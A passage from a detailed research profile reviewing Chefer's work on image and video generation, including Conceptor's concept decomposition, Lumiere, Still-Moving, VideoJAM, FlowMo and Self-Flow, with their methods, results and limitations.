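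Attend-and-Excite improved colour a great deal on Stable Diffusion but hardly at all on Sana, a newer model that already beats the corrected Stable Diffusion without any guidance. Newer generators can still be improved, since SynGen gained 0.12 on Sana. SynGen aligns the attention map of each colour word with that of its noun, while Attend-and-Excite only tries to make the noun's object appear. Attend-and-Excite had the highest score on Sana for the number of objects. Yamaki and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to Sana themselves, so the original developers might have got better results.

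In *FOCUS*, Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025) applied the Attend-and-Excite loss to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and to Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. Fifty people made 2,000 comparisons between pairs of images, for prompts with two to four subjects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, images made with the loss won 53% of their comparisons, against 45% for the unguided model. On FLUX.1 the figures were 49% and 46%, and five of the six automatic scores fell slightly. The researchers' own loss, which keeps the subjects' attention maps apart, won 58% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 54% on FLUX.1. This kind of guidance increased generation time by 138% on Stable Diffusion and 90% on FLUX.1. Bill and colleagues removed the slowdown by training a small add-on to reproduce the correction. With the Attend-and-Excite loss, the add-on won 56% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 50% on FLUX.1, where the unguided model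 won 51%.

So the original loss is no longer the best choice, and its benefit on strong generators is small. The failures still occur, and *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) shows hand-picked cases in which FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image get counts, positions or attributes wrong. Researchers also still use the method. *All-in-One Conditioning for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2026) builds on its public code, and FlowMo, which Chefer co-authored, extends the idea by correcting motion during video generation.

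### Conceptor: a concept as a mix of words

Attend-and-Excite strengthens a word without asking what the generator associates with it. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, took up that question with Conceptor. For a concept such as "nurse", Conceptor looks for a weighted mix of other words that makes Stable Diffusion produce the same kind of picture:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

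Each $w_i$ is the vector of one token in the text encoder's vocabulary, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers first generate 100 images of the concept. They narrow the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to the 5,000 that best match the average image. A small network then maps each token's vector to its weight.

The small network learns from the same task that Stable Diffusion was trained on. The researchers add random noise to the 100 images and have the frozen model predict that noise, with the weighted mix in place of the concept's name. They then train the small network to reduce the prediction error. A second term in the loss pushes the mix of all 5,000 tokens to point in nearly the same direction as the mix of the top 50, so that those 50 can represent the full set. When the researchers optimized each weight separately instead of learning the weights through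 a network, the similarity between the rebuilt and original images fell from 87.0 to 78.0 for a set of professions.

For each of 188 concepts, from "cat" to "elegance on a plate", they generated images from the mix and from the original prompt with the same starting noise. Conceptor's images had an average similarity of 86.2 to the originals, compared with 83.0 for the best alternative. Its FID, a distance between the statistics of two image sets where lower is better, was 9.8, compared with 18.2 for the next-best method and 7.1 between two batches of images from the original prompts. In a user study with 160 responses, 70% chose Conceptor's word list as the best description of a concept's images, and 27% chose an automatic caption.

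To explain a single picture, Conceptor removes one word at a time and regenerates the image from the same noise. If the result looks almost the same, the word is left out. One picture of sweet peppers was reduced to "pepper" and "fingers", apparently because of their shape. A picture of a construction crane depended partly on "stork". Lowering that word's weight changed the machine's structure, so both meanings of "crane" had shaped it. For "painter", 67 of 100 images needed at least one famous artist's name in the explanation, although the prompt named none.

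Some of the lists suggest social bias. The list for "secretary" included "wife", "girl" and "ladies", the one for "opera singer" included "obese", and the one for "pastor" included "Nigerian". Lowering the weights of such words changed the images, which is better evidence than the lists alone. The list for "journalist" included "jews". Chefer and colleagues say this association is not necessarily visible in the pictures, which makes it harder to interpret. It could be a hidden bias, or the word could have happened to help with predicting noise.

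This ambiguity comes from the method. There are far more words than dimensions in a word vector, so many different mixes can produce the same vector. In two dimensions, the vector (1, 1) could be one word or the sum of two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Chefer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the small network and the preference for short lists make the answer stable. When they repeated the procedure with new images and a new starting point, about 80% of the top ten words for concrete concepts reappeared on average, but only 58% of all 50. For abstract concepts, the figures were 72% and 51%. The top words are therefore fairly reliable, but the rest of the list is much less so. A word's meaning can also depend on the rest of the mix. "Link" alone produces a video game character, but in the mix for "bridge" it adds a solid span.

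More fundamentally, the mix is a different input that leads to similar pictures, not what the model computes from the word "nurse". It was better than the original word at removing noise from images of the concept, and Chefer and colleagues explain that it picks up additional features because they help with that task. Conceptor can therefore show that a set of words is enough to recreate a concept's images, but not that the model combines those words internally when given the ordinary prompt. The removal experiments have the same limit because they change the mix, not how the model processes the original word.

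## Training video and multimodal models

A video generator has to make each frame look right and fit the frames together over time. Its most visible failures are in the second task, such as limbs that appear and vanish or a runner who steps twice in a row on the same leg. Attend-and-Excite did not change the weights of an image generator, but most of Chefer's video work changes how a model is built or trained.

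### Lumiere: the whole clip at once

In many text-to-video models of 2022 and 2023, a base model generated widely spaced key frames, and further models filled in the frames between them, one short segment at a time. Bar-Tal, Chefer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Lumiere* that this design makes consistent motion hard to achieve. For example, if key frames of someone walking fall exactly one stride apart, the legs look the same in each, so the key frames don't show how the legs moved in between. The later models fill in that movement separately for each segment, so it may not be consistent from one segment to the next. These models are also trained on real key frames but then have to work from generated ones, so errors build up.

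Lumiere generates all 80 frames of a five-second clip together. It extends a text-to-image model, whose weights stay fixed, with new layers that connect the frames. The computation needed for attention across time grows with the square of the number of frames, so the network compresses the clip in both time and space and uses this attention only at the most compressed level. A second model then enlarges the frames from 128 by 128 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. It processes overlapping stretches of video and averages its predictions where they overlap to avoid visible jumps.

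Raters preferred Lumiere to every model in the comparison, including the commercial systems Pika and Gen-2, with about 400 judgments per question for each rival. However, they judged motion and quality together in a single question, choosing the video with "more motion and better quality", which suited a model whose main strength was motion. Lumiere did worse than Stable Video Diffusion on UCF101, a standard set of action videos, scoring 332 against 242 on FVD, the video counterpart of FID (lower is better). The rival models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date. Lumiere could not produce clips with several shots or scene changes.

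Chefer shared first authorship with Omer Bar-Tal and Omer Tov, and the paper credits six more people with core technical contributions.

### Still-Moving: learning a character from photographs

Users can teach an image generator a particular dog or drawing style from a few pictures. Putting the customized image layers into a video model often produces distorted or static clips, because the layers that handle time receive features unlike those they were trained on. For Lumiere, Bar-Tal and colleagues blended the original and customized weights and chose the proportions by hand.

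Chefer, Zada and colleagues (2024), in *Still-Moving*, looked for a more general solution. Chefer was the first author and did the work as a Google intern. The obvious remedy is to train on videos of the dog, but the user has only photographs. Repeating one picture many times gives a "frozen video", and training on those teaches the model to stop moving. The researchers therefore added a switch:

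1. Train a small add-on, the Motion Adapter, that makes the video model produce frozen clips.
2. Insert the customized image layers.
3. With the switch on, train a second add-on, the Spatial Adapter, on frozen videos of the new subject. Mix in 40 ordinary videos with the switch off.
4. Remove the Motion Adapter, so that the model moves again.

The Motion Adapter replaces each weight matrix $W$ in the attention across time with $W + \alpha AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 freezes the clip, and setting it to 0 restores normal motion. Setting it to −1, a value never used in training, increases the motion.

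For specific characters, Still-Moving's videos scored 0.772 for similarity to the reference images, compared with 0.724 for blended weights. For styles, the gain over simply inserting the new layers was negligible (0.673 compared with 0.670), although the videos matched their prompts much better. A frozen clip could also score well on both measures, so the votes of 31 participants, who preferred Still-Moving's motion, are important evidence. The method works only with video models built on an image model, and it inherits the customized image model's mistakes.

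### VideoJAM: the diagnosis

Chefer, this time as an intern at Meta, was the first author of *VideoJAM* (2025), written with Singer and colleagues. The researchers began with a 30-billion-parameter Meta model trained on about 100 million videos. In the videos it generated, a jogger repeatedly stepped on the same leg, and a hula hoop passed through the woman using it. Jogging is common in the training data, so the researchers suspected that the training objective caused such errors.

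The model learns by flow matching. Training mixes a video $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = tx + (1-t)\epsilon$, and the network $u$ has to predict the direction from the noise to the video, given a prompt $y$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, y, t) - (x - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

The model works on a compressed version of the video, but the principle is the same. Chefer and colleagues argue that colour and texture dominate the training error, so a network can reach a low loss while getting the movement wrong.

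To test the idea, they added noise to 35,000 training videos and measured the loss with the frames in order and again with them shuffled. If the network relies on the order of events, shuffling the frames should raise its loss. For a 4-billion-parameter model, shuffling made almost no difference until about step 60 of 100, and those early steps determine the coarse motion. After VideoJAM training, shuffling raised the loss sharply. Part of that rise may come from the new motion term, because the movement between shuffled frames is erratic and hard to predict.

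The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary training loss barely penalizes disordered motion. Chefer and colleagues go further, saying that the gap between image quality and motion "can be largely attributed" to the training objective, but the experiment doesn't establish that the loss is the main cause of bad motion in finished videos.

### VideoJAM: the change to training and the guidance step

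VideoJAM makes the network predict motion as well as appearance. An existing program estimates the optical flow of each training video, meaning how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames. The researchers turn this into a colour video, with colour for direction and opacity for distance, so that the model's existing compressor can process it. They scale the distance as

$$m = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{distance moved}}{0.15 \times \text{frame diagonal}}\right)$$

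In a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, any movement of about 54 pixels or more gets the maximum value of 1. A movement of 5 pixels gets 0.09. Without the factor of 0.15, it would get 0.014 and nearly disappear.

The network receives the noisy video and the noisy flow together and predicts both from one shared internal representation. The flow-matching loss above is applied to both predictions. This requires extending only two linear layers, one at the input and one at the output. The new input weights start at zero, so the flow initially has no effect and the network behaves as it did before. Fine-tuning then updates all the weights, not just the new ones. The researchers used 3 million videos from the original training set, less than 3% of it.

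Even so, a model that can predict motion may not make much use of the prediction when it generates a video. Chefer and colleagues therefore added Inner-Guidance, which extends a standard technique for making generators follow their prompts. At each step the model makes three predictions: one with everything, one without the prompt and one without the motion signal $d$. It then exaggerates the differences:

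$$\tilde{u} = u(x,d,y) + w_1\,[u(x,d,y) - u(x,d,\varnothing)] + w_2\,[u(x,d,y) - u(x,\varnothing,y)]$$

The default weights are $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 3$. Suppose the full prediction for some value is 1.0, dropping the prompt gives 0.8, and dropping the motion gives 0.9. The guided value is then $1.0 + 5 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.1 = 2.3$.

Earlier formulas for guiding a model with two signals treat them as independent, external inputs. In Inner-Guidance, the motion signal is the model's own unfinished prediction, which depends on the prompt and changes at every step, so the researchers derived a new formula. Inner-Guidance has no outside check on that prediction, so it can make a video match the predicted motion but presumably can't correct a wrong prediction.

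### VideoJAM: benchmark and ratings

The researchers also built a benchmark, VideoJAM-bench, because existing ones contained many nearly static scenes and fantastical events. Its 128 prompts cover basic motion, rotation, physics, and complex motion such as gymnastics. Five people judged each pair of videos, giving at least 640 responses for each competing model. The table shows how often they preferred the 30-billion-parameter VideoJAM model.

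| Rival | Match to prompt, % | Visual quality, % | Motion, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without VideoJAM | 71.9 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| CogVideo5B | 73.4 | 71.9 | 85.9 |
| Mochi | 56.1 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| Sora | 56.3 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| Kling 1.5 | 51.8 | 45.9 | 63.8 |

The first row is the most informative because the two models share an architecture and original training data. But the comparison has no control model given the same amount of extra training with the ordinary loss, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

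The results against commercial models are impressive for a system trained at only 256 by 256 pixels. However, the prompts came from held-out examples in Meta's own dataset, which may have favoured Meta's model. VideoJAM's lead was also much smaller on an automatic measure of motion, where it scored 92.4, against 92.0 for Runway and 91.7 for Sora. On visual quality, VideoJAM lost to Kling and was about level with Sora.

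Further tests on the 4-billion-parameter version help separate the effects of training and guidance. Raters preferred the full system's motion in 66.2% of comparisons with a version that lacked motion guidance. They preferred it in 80.2% of comparisons with a version that had no motion signal at all during generation, almost as often as against the original model (82.0%). Most of the benefit raters saw therefore seems to depend on the model predicting motion while it generates. Training accounts for more of the gain in the automatic score, which rose from 78.3 for the original model to 90.1 for the trained model without the motion signal, and to 93.7 for the full system.

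VideoJAM still performs poorly when the moving object is small in the frame, because the flow signal is then weak. It also has no explicit representation of physics. In one failed example, a football changes direction before the player's foot touches it.

In early 2025, VideoJAM claimed the best motion of any model. Its strongest rivals have since released newer versions, and developers now compare their own models with Kling v3 Pro and Runway Gen-4.5.

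### FlowMo: smoother motion without retraining

Few researchers can fine-tune a model as large as Meta's. *FlowMo* (Shaulov, Hazan et al., 2025) instead adjusts a trained video model while it generates, much as Attend-and-Excite does for images. Ariel Shaulov and Itay Hazan share first authorship, and Chefer is listed last, the position that usually goes to a senior author.

FlowMo measures how much each patch of the model's prediction changes from one frame to the next, then uses variance to measure how uneven those changes are. Changes of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0, while changes of 0, 0, 8 and 0 have the same total but a variance of 12. The method finds the patch with the highest variance, shifts the noisy video in the direction that lowers it, and runs the step again. It does this only in the first 12 steps, because later corrections damage fine detail.

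The researchers first had people rate several hundred generated videos to check that variance matches what people see. Among the videos with plenty of motion, the incoherent ones had higher variance from about the fifth step onward. But abrupt real events, such as a balloon bursting, would also have high variance, so the method could in principle smooth out motion that should be sudden.

On VideoJAM-bench, raters preferred the motion of the open model Wan2.1 with FlowMo in 44.3% of comparisons and without it in 16.2%. For CogVideoX, the figures were 43.0% and 17.6%. The amount of motion fell only slightly. FlowMo increased generation time from 99 to 234 seconds. It can't produce a kind of motion that the model never learned, so Shaulov and colleagues suggest adding motion objectives during training, as VideoJAM does.

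### Self-Flow: learning meaning without an outside encoder

Self-Flow addresses a broader weakness, which is that a generator can often remove noise from a patch using only the patches next to it, so it may learn little about what the whole picture shows. A popular remedy, REPA, trains the generator to match the internal features of DINOv2, a separate network that groups images by meaning.

*Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026), whose joint first authors are Chefer and Patrick Esser of Black Forest Labs, reports a problem with this remedy. When the team replaced the smallest DINOv2 encoder with stronger DINO versions, the generated images got worse. They concluded that a fixed outside encoder becomes a bottleneck, though the stronger encoders may instead have needed different training settings.

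Self-Flow gets the training signal from the generator itself:

1. Draw two noise levels at random, say 30% and 80%.
2. Give one level to a random subset of the tokens and the other level to the rest. The subset is about 25% of the tokens for images, 10% for video and 50% for audio.
3. Show this mixed version to the student, the network in training.
4. Show the teacher the same input with every token at the lower noise level, here 30%.
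5. Train the student to remove the noise and also to predict the teacher's internal features.

The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. After each step, its weights become 99.99% of their old values plus 0.01% of the student's. The student makes its prediction from a layer about 30% of the way through the network, and the target comes from a layer about 70% of the way through, where the features carry more meaning. The full loss is

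$$L = L_{gen} - 0.8\,\cos(h_{student}, f_{teacher})$$

where $L_{gen}$ is the flow-matching loss, $f_{teacher}$ is the teacher's features and $h_{student}$ is the student's prediction of them. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. To predict the features of a very noisy patch, the student has to use cleaner patches elsewhere in the picture.

Hiding some tokens completely, or giving every token its own noise level, made the images worse. In normal generation all tokens have the same amount of noise, and those schemes rarely train the network on that case. Using only two noise levels keeps training closer to normal generation.

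The table compares Self-Flow with plain flow matching, the best outside encoder in each test, and SRA, an earlier method that also aligns a model with its own features. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Test | Plain | Outside encoder | SRA | Self-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images, FID | 8.30 | 5.89 | 7.27 | 5.70 |
| Text-to-image, FID | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| Video, FVD | 50.95 | 49.59 | 49.75 | 47.81 |
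| Audio, Fréchet distance | 148.9 | 148.9 | 147.2 | 145.6 |

Self-Flow has the best score in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. On ImageNet it overtook REPA only after about 3 million training steps, and REPA kept a better score on another quality measure. Chefer and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training data included ImageNet, which gave REPA an advantage there. In text-to-image generation, Self-Flow converged about 2.8 times faster than REPA, but SRA had already beaten REPA without an outside encoder. The case against outside encoders is strongest for video, where two of the three encoders gave worse FVD scores than plain flow matching. For audio, REPA left the main score practically unchanged and slightly improved two others, although the researchers write that it "degrades" the results.

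Self-Flow's advantage over REPA grew as the models grew from 290 million to 1 billion parameters, and a Self-Flow model with 625 million parameters beat a REPA model with 1 billion. This is encouraging, but all four model sizes are small compared with the 30-billion-parameter model used in VideoJAM. The researchers also trained single models on images, video and audio together. They tried five ways of weighting the three types of data, and Self-Flow improved every measure under all of them, with gains of 3% to 9% for images and at most about 3% for audio.

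In a robotics test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 73,500 recorded robot episodes to predict video frames and robot actions together. In simulation, Self-Flow learned faster than plain flow matching. By the end of training, the two methods performed similarly on single-object tasks, but Self-Flow stayed ahead on harder ones, such as opening a drawer and putting something inside. The researchers ran this last group of tasks only 14 times, in two rounds of seven, so one success changes the rate by about 7 percentage points.

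In Self-Flow, the teacher's extra pass adds compute to each training step, and the random distribution of noise levels needs tuning. Chefer and colleagues argue that faster convergence justifies the extra compute.

### FLUX 3 and Chefer's views on what comes next

Black Forest Labs has since adopted the method for FLUX 3, its model for images, video and audio. In its announcement, the company says FLUX 3 "builds on Self-Flow" with much more computing power and data. In the company's preliminary comparisons, people preferred FLUX 3's videos to Kling v3 Pro's in 60% of cases and to Runway Gen-4.5's in 77%, but to Seedance 2.0's in only 52%. The company has not said how much Self-Flow contributed, but promises technical details later. It has also built an open-weight robot-control model, FLUX 3 Action, on the same base.

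In abstracts for a Reversim keynote in October 2025 and for the Jena lecture, Chefer argues that researchers can fix generators' errors by understanding how the generators work, without more data or larger models. VideoJAM best supports that view, because a specific diagnosis led to a small change in the network, which improved motion using videos the model's developers already had.

Self-Flow supports a weaker claim, that understanding a model's weaknesses seems to make scale more productive but doesn't remove the need for it. It beats rival methods at the same model size and with the same data, so better training can partly replace scale. But it is a new way to train a generator, not a repair to a finished one, and one of its main selling points is that it improves more as models grow. Black Forest Labs then scaled it up considerably for FLUX 3.

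Chefer expects the next step to be "world models" that combine vision, language and audio. The lay summary of *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* on ICML's website also presents the method, Self-Flow, as a path toward such models. When the researchers fine-tuned models to generate video with sound, those first trained on images, video and audio produced better video than those trained on video alone, which supports combining different kinds of data. Language is less developed in this work because Self-Flow's models take text as a prompt but do not generate it as a separate output. Black Forest Labs says a future goal is a single model that predicts language, perception and action.

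Chefer appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, safety or regulation beyond brief notes on misuse in co-authored papers, such as a call in *Lumiere* for tools to detect bias and malicious uses.
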